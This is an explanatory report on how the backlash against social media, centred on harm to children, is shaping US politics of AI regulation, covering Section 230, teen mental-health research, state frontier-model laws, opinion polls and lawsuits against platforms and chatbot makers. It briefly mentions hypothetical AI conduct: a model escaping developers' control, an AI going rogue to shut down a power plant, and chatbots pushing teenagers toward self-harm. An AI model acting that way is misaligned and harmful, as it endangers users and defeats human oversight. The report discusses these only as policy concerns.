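# How the Backlash Against Social Media Is Shaping the Politics of AI Regulation

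## The backlash against social media and the two kinds of AI rules it could affect

The backlash against social media is the campaigns, lawsuits, laws and loss of trust that companies such as Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), TikTok, Snap and YouTube have faced since the late 2010s, mostly over harm to children. In the United States it has led to dozens of state laws and many court cases, but very little federal legislation. It now also affects the politics of artificial intelligence. Many voters and lawmakers believe that governments acted too late on social media and do not want to repeat the mistake with AI. *Politicians couldn't keep kids off social media. They'll try again with AI* (Smith, 2026) describes leaders of both parties, in Washington and in the state capitals, confronting AI before it becomes as common as short video.

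People have very different worries about AI, though. A parent may worry about a chatbot that befriends a lonely teenager, while a researcher at an AI company may worry about a future model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developers' control. The backlash grew out of worries like the parent's. It is harder to say how far the resulting laws and alliances can address the researcher's, and the answer depends on some history.

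### Two laws from the 1990s

Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024), a service is protected from a claim if it counts as an online service (the definition is broad), the claim would treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the content came from someone else. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user, but a suit against Facebook will almost certainly fail. The law also protects services that take down objectionable material in good faith. Exceptions include federal crimes, intellectual property and, since 2018, sex trafficking.

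Courts have read Section 230's liability shield broadly. Most have held that it covers "neutral" algorithms, which treat the disputed content like any other. But two limits on the shield matter for AI. First, design-defect claims, which argue that a product's design rather than its users' speech caused the harm, have had mixed results, so lawyers still have room to bring them. Second, the shield does not cover content that a company develops itself, so it may not apply to a chatbot's replies, which come from the company's own model. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch is among those who have said so publicly, according to *Section 230 Reform*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring. If that view prevails, chatbot makers will start out more exposed to lawsuits than social media companies ever were.

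The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) regulates the collection of children's data. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), the latest version of the regulations implementing the law, requires websites to notify parents and obtain their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The rule applies to sites aimed at children and to sites with "actual knowledge" that they are collecting a child's data. It therefore mostly doesn't cover general services that don't know their users' ages, and services have been able to avoid knowing by only asking users to tick a box or type in a birthday. COPPA also does not regulate what a child sees, who can message the child, or how long the feed scrolls.

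Senator Edward Markey, who wrote COPPA as a member of the House, has been trying to modernise it since 2011. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that his update, which extends the protections to teenagers, had passed the Senate without objection. In mid-November, senators still saw the annual defence bill, the NDAA, as a chance to advance online safety legislation (Mollenkamp, 2026).

Lobbying is part of the reason Congress has done so little for so long to regulate social media. In *Congress hasn't been able to make social media safer. Here's why*, published by CNN in early 2024, Fung reported that industry advocates spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising against a 2022 bill on app stores, which never reached the Senate floor. Fung's sources also described senators who block a rival's bill until their own moves. The parties' disagreement over Section 230 is a deeper obstacle.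 Conservatives dislike it because they think it lets companies censor the right, and Democrats because they think it shields companies from responsibility for hate speech and election lies, so they have not agreed on a bill, even though both dislike the law. In March 2026, thirty years after the law passed, a Senate committee was still hearing testimony on whether to change it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026).

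The First Amendment protects most speech from government restriction, including much of what platforms publish. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), which would give platforms a duty of care towards minors, won 91 votes in the Senate in 2024 but stalled in the House over free speech concerns.

### How the backlash grew

The scandal that first turned many people against Facebook was mainly about privacy, not children. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, testified in Congress for two days, but Congress did not pass a general privacy law.

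Children became central to the backlash in September 2021, when Frances Haugen, a Facebook employee, leaked thousands of internal documents. In one company study, about a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22% said it improved them. *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era* (Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues, 2026), a report by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, calls the leak a "political earthquake" and notes that it came 17 years after Facebook's launch. Two years after the leak, Arturo Béjar, who had led research at Instagram, came forward with a survey in which 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the past week.

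In January 2024 Zuckerberg apologised at a Senate hearing to parents who believed that social media had driven their children to suicide. That year the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt published *The Anxious Generation*, which blames smartphones and social media for a collapse in teenagers' mental health. By the end of the year Australia had approved a ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Bereaved parents had become the movement's most visible campaigners. The Lost Screen Memorial, an installation in Los Angeles in February 2026, displayed giant smartphones with pictures of 50 children who had died after online harm. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) opens with a photograph of it. By February 2026 social media companies were defending themselves in state and federal trials, and families had begun to sue chatbot makers too.

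### Did social media cause the decline in teenagers' mental health?

Part of the disagreement among researchers comes from treating two questions as one. Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate them in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of that year's World Happiness Report. The first is whether the products are safe for an ordinary teenage user now. The second is whether their spread in the early 2010s caused the rise in depression and anxiety that soon followed in many Western countries. Haidt and Rausch answer the first with a firm no and the second with a more tentative yes. They argue, plausibly, that the dispute is about depression and anxiety, and that nobody disputes direct harms such as sextortion, cyberbullying and contact with predators.

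*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) provides the best experimental evidence that social media harms mental health. It pools 32 randomised trials, with 5,544 participants in total, that tested telling people to cut down on social media or stop. Haidt and Rausch report that depression fell by 0.19 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.28 (a measure called Hedges' g). The effect on depression is modest but real, and would leave the average participant less depressed than about 58% of the comparison group. However, the participants were college students and other adults, with an average age of about 23, so the trials are only indirect evidence about 14-year-olds. Participants also knew whether they were cutting down, and many will have expected to feel better.

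The psychologist Chris Ferguson, a sceptic, pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.088, with a confidence interval from −0.018 to 0.197, which he interpreted as no reliable effect. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues, in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, objected that he had not looked at how long each experiment lasted. In a reanalysis that Haidt and Rausch cite, breaks of under a week made people feel worse (−0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (0.156). The two sides' estimates are closer than their conclusions, since Ferguson's interval just includes the 0.19 that his opponents rely on.

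Neither analysis provides much evidence about what happens when everyone quits social media at the same time. Haidt and Rausch describe a study of US students who wanted about $50 to give up TikTok or Instagram for a month, but would have paid to be rid of the apps if most of their campus quit too. A trial that takes one student off a network everyone else still uses will not measure any added benefit of quitting together.

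The evidence is thinner on the historical question. *Connected but at Risk*, a review of research on young people, cites analyses of several large datasets in which digital technology use explains at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' wellbeing, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Haidt and Rausch reply that such figures combine light users with heavy ones and boys with girls. In a British sample of 10,904 14-year-olds, those who used social media for at least five hours a day were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who used it for less than one hour. Both findings can be true, because a higher risk among a minority of users adds little to the variation across all users. But such a survey cannot show whether social media use causes depression in teenagers or depression leads them to use it more.

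Regional differences are also hard to explain under the strong claim. In the *Executive summary* of the same World Happiness Report, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) point out that young people have become much less happy in North America and Western Europe, but that elsewhere their happiness has not fallen relative to adults', though social media is just as prevalent. Expert summaries don't settle the matter either. In *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that they shared fewer than 1% of their sources.

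Social media seems to expose many children to serious direct harm, and heavy use probably worsens some teenagers' mental health, but it is unclear how much of the decline in teenage mental health it explains. Politicians who say "we acted too late" tend to assume it explains much of the decline. The direct harms are bad enough to support that lesson without the assumption, but politicians who apply the lesson to AI should know that the evidence for the direct harms is stronger.

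### Rules on products and rules on frontier models

Most AI laws inspired by the backlash govern products people use, such as chatbots, image generators and the platforms where deepfakes spread. Other laws govern how companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. These laws aim to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that advanced AI contributes to mass deaths, very large damage or loss of human control.

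The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 is a clear example of a product rule. It requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-made fakes, when the person depicted asks them to. The process depends on a victim who notices the harm and can file a request, and on a specific image that the platform can delete.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, regulates AI developers. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and must report critical safety incidents to the state. The law also protects employee whistleblowers. It defines a catastrophe, roughly, as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

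Removal requests and age checks would not help if a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. There would be no image or depicted person for a removal request to cover, and a single success by one user could be one too many. An age check would not stop an adult. If the trouble begins while the company is still testing the model on its own computers, there may be no users at all. Conversely, a companion chatbot, an AI service built to act as a friend or partner, might coax a 14-year-old towards self-harm without coming near SB 53's threshold, and it might run on a model too small for the law to cover.

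Some policy tools suit both kinds of AI rules. Facebook held Haugen's documents for years, and outsiders learned of them only because she copied them while working there. AI developers also know things about their models that outsiders cannot see, so whistleblower protection is as useful at AI companies as it was at Facebook. A duty of care, which legally requires reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, could in principle cover pandemics as well as eating disorders, though a court would find it much easier to say what was foreseeable about the eating disorders.

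### What carries over, and what it could do

Public opinion is the most obvious thing to carry over from the fight over social media to the fight over AI. Brookings' *The coming AI backlash will shape future regulation* (2025), a commentary from a Washington think tank, observed that doubts about new technology divide Republicans and Democrats less than most issues do, and predicted that public alarm would lead to regulation of AI, as it had for cars and television.

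People and organisations also carry over from the social media debate to the AI debate. Danny Weiss, who explained the deadlock over social media to CNN in 2024 as Common Sense Media's chief advocacy officer, co-wrote its 2026 report, which discusses AI companions at length. Legal tools such as age checks, duties of care and design-defect claims carry over too, as does voter support. In the 2026 Senate race in Texas, the Democrat, James Talarico, endorsed a social media ban for under-16s, while his Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, was suing technology companies as the state's attorney general. CBS News' *Fears about kids' online safety unite Democrats and Republicans* described this convergence in October.

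People who worry about catastrophic risk from AI have clear reasons to welcome the backlash. Parents far outnumber AI safety specialists, and a legislator who takes up AI because of a chatbot may still be involved when rules on frontier models come to a vote. Drafters can borrow existing reporting duties and whistleblower clauses instead of writing new ones. Lawmakers who regret acting late on Facebook may also regulate AI companies sooner, while the companies are younger and their habits less fixed. This could be the largest benefit, because a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe does little good after one.

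The backlash could also crowd out frontier AI safety laws, because legislatures have limited time and child safety easily fills it. Sieff, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress*, counted 19 bills at a single House subcommittee hearing. After passing a law on companion chatbots, politicians might feel they have dealt with AI even though they haven't regulated the most dangerous models. Crowding out is hard to prove, since nobody can observe the frontier safety law that a legislature would otherwise have passed. The evidence, if there is any, would be frontier safety bills that lost their sponsors or hearings to a children's bill.

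Lawmakers can also use child safety as a bargaining chip. *The House Throws Spaghetti at the Wall*, an analysis by the digital rights group Public Knowledge, cited reports that lawmakers had considered combining a federal moratorium on state AI laws with the House's package of children's bills and passing both as part of the defence bill. Such a deal could give parents something they want while removing state laws on catastrophic risk.

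Court challenges are the remaining risk. In most challenges to state laws that limit minors' access to social media, federal trial judges have sided with the platforms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026). That may be changing, since one federal appeals court has let Florida's law take effect while the case continues and another has rejected a challenge to Ohio's. But lawmakers who copy a social media statute into an AI bill may copy its constitutional weakness too, and rulings on social media laws can also affect other AI laws. Judges have generally been more willing to uphold laws that make companies disclose plain facts, such as their terms of service, than laws that restrict speech. However, a federal appeals court held that New York's law requiring platforms to publish a policy on "hateful conduct" would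 be unconstitutional if it forced them to adopt the state's definition. Frontier safety laws work largely through disclosure, so a case about hateful posts could determine how much a state may make an AI developer publish about its most dangerous models.

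## What polls say about distrust of social media and support for AI rules

Politicians and campaigners often cite polls to argue that Americans now want rules on AI because of what they learned from social media. That argument combines three claims. Pollsters have plenty of evidence for the first, that distrust of both industries is widespread. They have much less on whether the same people distrust both, and almost none on whether distrust of social media makes people support AI rules.

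### Trust in technology companies

Gallup added "large technology companies" to its yearly list of institutions in 2020, when 32% of adults had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in them. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* puts the figure at 20% in June 2026, the lowest so far. The share with very little or no confidence rose from 32% to 41% in a single year, and no other institution on the list had a similar increase. Confidence in Congress is lower still, at 9%, according to the detailed results in Gallup (2026).

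Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports a similar change among voters. In June, 52% of 1,002 registered voters called Big Tech a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and 47% chose government. In 2019, 58% chose government and 35% chose Big Tech. Mothers were one of the few groups that still named government as the bigger threat, by 8 points. This suggests that parents may not be driving the change, though a subgroup of a 1,002-person sample is small.

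Neither pollster asked about social media by name. "Large technology companies" includes Apple, Amazon and Microsoft as well as Meta. The label matters a lot, as 59% of Americans viewed the "computer industry" positively in Gallup's *Farming, Computer, Restaurant Industries Lead U.S. Ratings*, from August 2025, ranking it second among 25 business sectors.

Trust in the companies that build and use AI is low too. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey with Bentley University, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier but above the 2023 and 2024 levels.

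Concern about AI rose early and then levelled off. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults from late June, in which 52% were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021 and reached 52% by 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Among adults under 30, however, concern has kept climbing, from 31% in 2021 to 55% now. A worsening job outlook would explain this rise at least as well as their having grown up with social media, since 73% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years ago.

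### Support for AI rules

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, but the share who say so depends on the answers a pollster offers. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 74% of 1,397 adults interviewed by phone in March 2026 said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 1,330 adult citizens could also choose "about the right amount", and 65% chose "too little". The Center Square, a news service, polled 2,585 people in early June and found that 45% chose "too little" and 23% were content with the current amount. The 45% was still more than three times the 13% who thought there was too much regulation.

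Democrats support AI rules more than Republicans do, but the gap is narrower than on most issues. In the Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans chose "too little". Respondents were also asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas. The "about the same" share was largest for AI regulation, at 24%. Answers on AI still divided by party, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying Harris would have done better.

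Support also stays high when pollsters mention a drawback. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of both Republicans and independents. Support is weaker when the question mentions China. In March, Napolitan News Service (2026), run by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, asked 1,000 voters which was the bigger risk, light regulation or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Of those, 43% chose light regulation, 33% chose strict rules, and 23% were not sure. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that a majority preferred stricter rules when they had to choose. Republicans were less supportive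 than Democrats, but more of them were for stricter rules than against.

Most people who want the government to regulate AI doubt that it can. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to do it effectively, up from 62% in 2024. Since Trump returned to office, that share has fallen from 70% to 61% among Republicans and risen from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Democrats want federal rules more than Republicans do but now have less faith in the federal government, which might help explain why state laws have so many defenders.

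The largest majorities support protecting children from chatbots, and campaigners paid for most of the polls that found this. The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes federal limits on state AI laws, polled 2,000 adults with YouGov for *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*, published in autumn 2025. It found that 90% thought families should be able to sue an AI company whose product contributed to a child's suicide, sexual exploitation or addiction. More than 90% of both Trump and Harris voters would prohibit chatbots that have sexual conversations with minors. The National Parents Union, which lobbies against the House's package of children's online safety bills because it considers them too weak, reports in *NPU Poll* (2026) that at least 79% of parents supported each chatbot guardrail it tested, with almost no difference by party.

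These organisations have a stake in the results, but neutral pollsters would be very unlikely to find most Americans in favour of sexual chatbots for minors. On less lurid questions, opinion is probably less settled than these margins suggest. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), another Institute for Family Studies report, surveyed nearly 6,200 Americans and offered more nuanced answer options on children having AI friends. Sixty-three percent were opposed, including 23% who would allow it in exceptional cases. Another 30% thought AI companions were all right if they did not replace human friends.

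### How wording moves the answer

In November 2025, two organisations with opposite interests polled the public on whether Congress should override state AI laws, and each got a result that supported its position. The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* asked about a provision in a military spending bill that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence", which 57% opposed and 19% supported. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters between 22 and 24 November for *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy* (2025), and 75% wanted such a policy.

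A single national policy that replaces state laws has much the same effect as a federal block on state laws. The Institute for Family Studies described what states would lose, while TechNet described what the country would gain. Neither told respondents whether there would be federal rules or what they would contain. Someone could sensibly give both answers if they pictured a strong federal law when TechNet asked and no federal law when YouGov asked.

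The mention of a military spending bill probably made little difference. Toscano and Bailey (2025), in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*, had already asked 763 voters in June about blocking state regulation for ten years, without mentioning the military. Of those voters, 55% were opposed, 18% were in favour and about a quarter took neither side. In the same month, according to TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Toplines Document* (2025), 76% preferred one national policy and 24% wanted states to set policy. TechNet's respondents had just read or heard its description of AI development laws, and none were counted as unsure.

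In May 2025, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media commissioned a poll of 1,022 voters on a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws. *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 73% wanted both the federal government and the states to regulate AI. When asked about the freeze as a provision in the budget bill, 59% opposed it, and 70% opposed it when the question mentioned the danger to children's online protections. The two questions differ in other ways, so the whole 11-point gap can't be attributed to concern for children, but the higher opposition is helpful to the advocates who now lead with child safety.

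The most quoted figure in this debate comes from a lopsided choice. In the 2025 Institute for Family Studies poll, YouGov asked whether Congress should give higher priority to preventing state laws that could burden technology companies or to guardrails protecting children from addiction, sexual exploitation and suicide. Ninety percent chose the guardrails. Few people would choose the first option, whatever they thought about AI, and Congress could do both, as the House's negotiators knew. Even so, Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* cites the figure in the dispute over whether people worried about catastrophic risk should back the child safety cause.

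Some polls are closer to advocacy than to measurement. For its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2026), Tech Oversight, which campaigns against large technology companies, told 1,000 voters about buried research and the targeting of four-year-olds before asking whether "Big Tech" should be held accountable. The answers show how people react to the allegations, not what they thought beforehand. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety regulation, found in its *New Polling* that 81% of voters in states with competitive Senate races preferred guardrails and 6% preferred no regulation. Hardly anyone in politics proposes no regulation at all, so the comparison reveals little about support for a particular law.

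### Do the same people distrust both industries?

National totals can't show whether the people who distrust technology companies are the same people who distrust companies' handling of AI. Pew found that 59% of adults lacked confidence in companies to handle AI responsibly, and Gallup found that 41% had very little or no confidence in large technology companies. Because these figures add up to 100%, the two groups could in principle not overlap at all, or everyone in Gallup's 41% could also belong to Pew's 59%.

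Common Sense Media asked the same adults about social media and AI. Vilcarino (2026), in *'Not Meant for Children'*, reports that six in ten wanted age verification for social media and gaming platforms, and more than half wanted it for AI chatbots. Because those shares add up to more than 100%, at least a tenth of adults must want both. The real overlap is surely much larger, since anyone who thinks a website should check ages will probably think the same of a chatbot. But people can want age checks without distrusting either industry.

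Party differences also suggest that distrust of technology companies and distrust of AI overlap. Gallup finds that Republicans typically have more confidence than Democrats in large technology companies. They also trust AI more. In a Pew survey, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats said they lacked confidence in AI companies. But a pattern across parties may not hold among the individuals within them. Republicans who distrust Facebook over censorship, for example, might be relaxed about AI.

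The distinction between social media companies and AI companies is also partly artificial, because Google and Meta run social platforms and build frontier models. A respondent who distrusts Google because of YouTube already distrusts an AI company. The distinction matters more for OpenAI and Anthropic, which did not start as social media companies, though it is unclear whether people answering Gallup's question have them in mind.

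Many people, then, probably distrust both industries. To measure how many, a pollster would have to ask the same people separate questions about social media companies and AI companies, and publish the share who distrust both.

### Does distrust of social media cause support for AI rules?

The Institute for Family Studies seems to assume that distrust of social media leads people to support AI rules. Its 2025 report concluded that an overwhelming majority of Americans "clearly do not want to experience another Section 230". The institute may be right, but its poll could not show this because none of the four AI questions, all printed in the appendix, mentions Section 230 or social media.

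Annenberg's survey comes closest to testing what drives support for AI rules, because it compares that support among people with different expectations about AI. It found that 83% of people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative thought the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive impact. Pessimism about AI therefore goes with support for rules, but it can't be the only reason for it. Distrust of companies or a belief that powerful technologies need rules could account for some of the rest. Annenberg's published findings don't cover views of social media.

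The trends have good alternative explanations. One is that Americans have lost confidence in institutions generally. Average confidence across the 14 institutions that Gallup has tracked since 1993 is 27%, one point above the record low. Another is partisanship. In its survey the year before, Gallup (2025) found that Democrats' confidence in large technology companies had fallen by double digits after the change of president. Several technology executives had visibly moved closer to Trump by then, which would put off Democrats whether or not they worried about Instagram's effects on teenagers.

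AI could also be making people distrust Big Tech. Strong distrust of large technology companies rose nine points in Gallup's polling between 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, the share of Americans who told Bentley and Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39%. Chris Anderson, the Democrat on the bipartisan team that runs the Fox News poll, linked voters' fear of Big Tech to AI's arrival in daily life.

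The earlier trend is evidence against a close link, in either direction, between distrust of large technology companies and opinion about AI. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% to 31%, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved. Gallup describes confidence in large technology companies as falling steadily since 2020. If distrust of those companies strongly shaped opinion about AI, that opinion should have worsened over those two years. This is weak evidence, since millions of people were also trying chatbots for the first time and some of them liked them.

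Two kinds of study would give better evidence. A panel study would interview the same people repeatedly and check whether those who lost trust in social media companies later became more likely to support AI rules. An experiment would remind a random half of a sample about the harms of social media and then ask everyone about AI rules. Toscano and Stone already randomise what respondents read about election candidates, so pollsters could run such an experiment cheaply. Until someone does, the claim that distrust of social media increases support for AI rules is a reasonable guess. Lawmakers say that regret over social media motivates them, and voters may feel the same, but lawmakers' statements are better evidence of their own motives than of voters' motives.

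### Children, jobs, data centres and catastrophe

Voters dislike many things about AI, and the polls that measure each dislike use such different questions that comparing the percentages is misleading.

| Concern | What people answered | Result | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Will AI lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years? | 71% yes | McClain and Park |
| Data centres | Support or oppose one in your community? | 65% oppose, 24% support | Quinnipiac University |
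| Children | Should Congress put child guardrails ahead of blocking state laws? | 90% yes | Institute for Family Studies (campaigner) |
| Catastrophic risk | Major fines if an AI goes rogue and shuts down a power plant? | 69% yes | Toscano and Stone (campaigner) |

A prediction about jobs, an objection to a local building project and a wish to fine a company are different attitudes, so the table doesn't show that Americans care more about children than about jobs.

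Toscano and Stone did ask about some of these harms together, in a question about whether a company should face major fines or penalties in five situations. Support was 70% if an AI convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. It fell to 58% for a major error in a legal case and 43% for wrong help with studying. This is the best polling evidence that voters who want to punish companies for harming children would accept similar penalties for catastrophic harms. But punishing a company after a disaster is easy to support, and the question did not cover duties imposed beforehand, which are mostly what frontier safety laws require.

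People worry more about AI's effect on jobs in general than about losing their own. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Support for government action to prevent AI job losses still rose from 43% in April 2023 to 72% in January 2026, according to Ipsos surveys cited in FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*.

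Opposition to data centres is based on more concrete concerns. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72% of those who opposed having one nearby cited electricity costs and 64% cited water use. The answer options also affect the results. Annenberg's poll, which included a neutral option, found 49% opposed, 21% in favour and 30% neutral.

Parents worry more about health, crime and education than about AI. When Toscano and Stone asked registered voters with children at home about their children's future, 51% worried about health, 50% about crime and 47% about the quality of education. Smaller, nearly equal shares worried about how technology is changing childhood (39%) and what AI would do to their children's job prospects (38%).

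When Fox News asked voters in June to describe AI in their own words, 10% called it frightening or dangerous, 5% mentioned threats to jobs, and 1% each mentioned science-fiction fears and stopping data centres. Harm to children is not among the answers Fox lists, which suggests that people rarely think of it first when they hear "AI", however strongly they respond when a pollster raises it.

All of these worries matter much less to voters than the cost of living, and a voter who is hostile to AI can still vote based on prices. NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters in early March to name the most important issue facing the country. Inflation and the cost of living drew 26%, as did threats to democracy, followed by immigration at 13% and jobs and the economy at 11%. NBC did not offer AI as an answer, and only 1% volunteered an issue that was not on the list. When NBC asked the same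 voters about AI directly, 57% said its risks outweighed its benefits and 34% said the reverse.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI in the spring. When NBC asked which party would handle AI better, 20% chose Republicans, 19% chose Democrats, 24% thought they were about the same and 33% thought neither would do a good job. Fox News (2026) found in April that voters favoured Democrats by 51% to 46%. The results differ mostly because the polls offered different choices, since more than half of NBC's voters did not pick a party.

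Toscano and Stone's candidate experiment tests whether a stance on AI could move votes. Each respondent learned of a Democratic or Republican candidate who took one of three positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state regulation of AI, or speeding up permits for power plants that serve data centres. The researchers assigned party and position at random, so differences between the groups reflect the positions. Supporting liability helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Supporting limits on state laws hurt them, especially among Republicans in Michigan and Louisiana, though Republicans nationally were fairly neutral. Toscano and Stone caution against relying too heavily on what people say about changing their vote. Respondents who know little else about a candidate will also give the AI position far more weight than voters in November who know the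 candidate's record and views on taxes.

### Extinction warnings and concrete harms

People who worry about catastrophic risk have to decide whether to talk about it directly. Message tests so far suggest that warnings of extinction are poor at getting people to act.

The Social Change Lab, a British group that researches social movements, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some actual behaviour. It did not test harm to children as a separate message, and British adults may respond differently from Americans.

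*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) reports a message test that did include risks to children. Among 1,063 respondents, risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues favour mobilising the public around everyday harms, so they had a reason to want this result, but it agrees with the British trial.

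Neither test shows that extinction warnings are useless, because a message that leaves most adults unmoved might still persuade the few hundred legislators, officials and researchers who write frontier safety laws. People's willingness to sign a petition is also a poor guide to whether it asks for the right thing. Someone moved by electricity bills may want cheaper power and have no opinion on how companies test their models.

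Some critics of the AI safety movement argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harms AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophic risk but did not reduce concern about immediate harms.

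This is good evidence that the two kinds of worry do not compete in readers' minds, at least in the minutes after they see a headline. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe crowds out concern about present harms. The worry with the social media backlash is the reverse, that child safety, a present concern with enormous support, crowds out action on catastrophe.

This null result does not show the reverse, that attention to immediate harms leaves concern about catastrophic risk intact. Immediate harms started with a large lead in public concern, so a few frightening headlines were unlikely to change much, and catastrophic risk has no such lead. The crowding out that matters would also happen mainly in legislatures, because a survey respondent can be very worried about both risks at once, while a committee chair with room for one AI bill in a session has to choose. A closer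 test would have people read about chatbots and children and then ask how strongly they support frontier safety laws, though it still would not measure how legislators choose between bills.

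## Lawsuits over social media harm and the suits against chatbot makers that followed

Congress has left Section 230 alone, so people who wanted to hold social media companies responsible for harm to children sued them, and in 2026 they began to win. By then, some of the same lawyers were suing chatbot makers, and in November California sued OpenAI over a danger largely unrelated to children.

### How plaintiffs got round Section 230

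Section 230 covers only what other people post, so a plaintiff can avoid it by suing over something the company made itself, usually the product's design or the company's statements about it.

The design-defect claim owes a lot to *Lemmon v. Snap*, a lawsuit over a car crash. In 2017 three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at over 100 miles an hour, shortly after one of them had opened a Snapchat filter, since removed, that displayed the user's speed. Parents sued Snap for negligent design, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let the suit go ahead. The judges reasoned that Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product was separate from its role as a publisher, and that it could have removed the filter without changing anything its users had posted.

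Lawyers for teenagers who say they became addicted to social media focus on features the company built, such as autoplay, rather than on the posts. They argue that the company owed users reasonable care in designing those features, as a carmaker does with brakes, and could have changed them without reviewing a single post. They use internal documents to show that staff foresaw the harm. They must also persuade a jury that the features injured the particular plaintiff, which is the hardest part because autoplay can't addict anyone without videos to play. The defence can always answer that the videos did the damage and that other users made them.

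Judges disagree about which features pass the test. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland who oversees the national litigation, went through them one at a time in 2023. She let claims about weak parental controls and age checks continue, but held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds. Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees parallel cases in California's state courts, rejected the strict product liability claims that year but let a broad negligence claim about addictive design go forward.

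State attorneys general have a simpler argument, based on consumer protection laws that forbid businesses from misleading the public. If Meta tells parents that Instagram is safe while its own staff warn otherwise, the misleading statement comes from Meta, not from a user.

### The 2026 verdicts

In March 2026 a jury in Kuhl's court delivered the first verdict in an addiction case. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley, said she became addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

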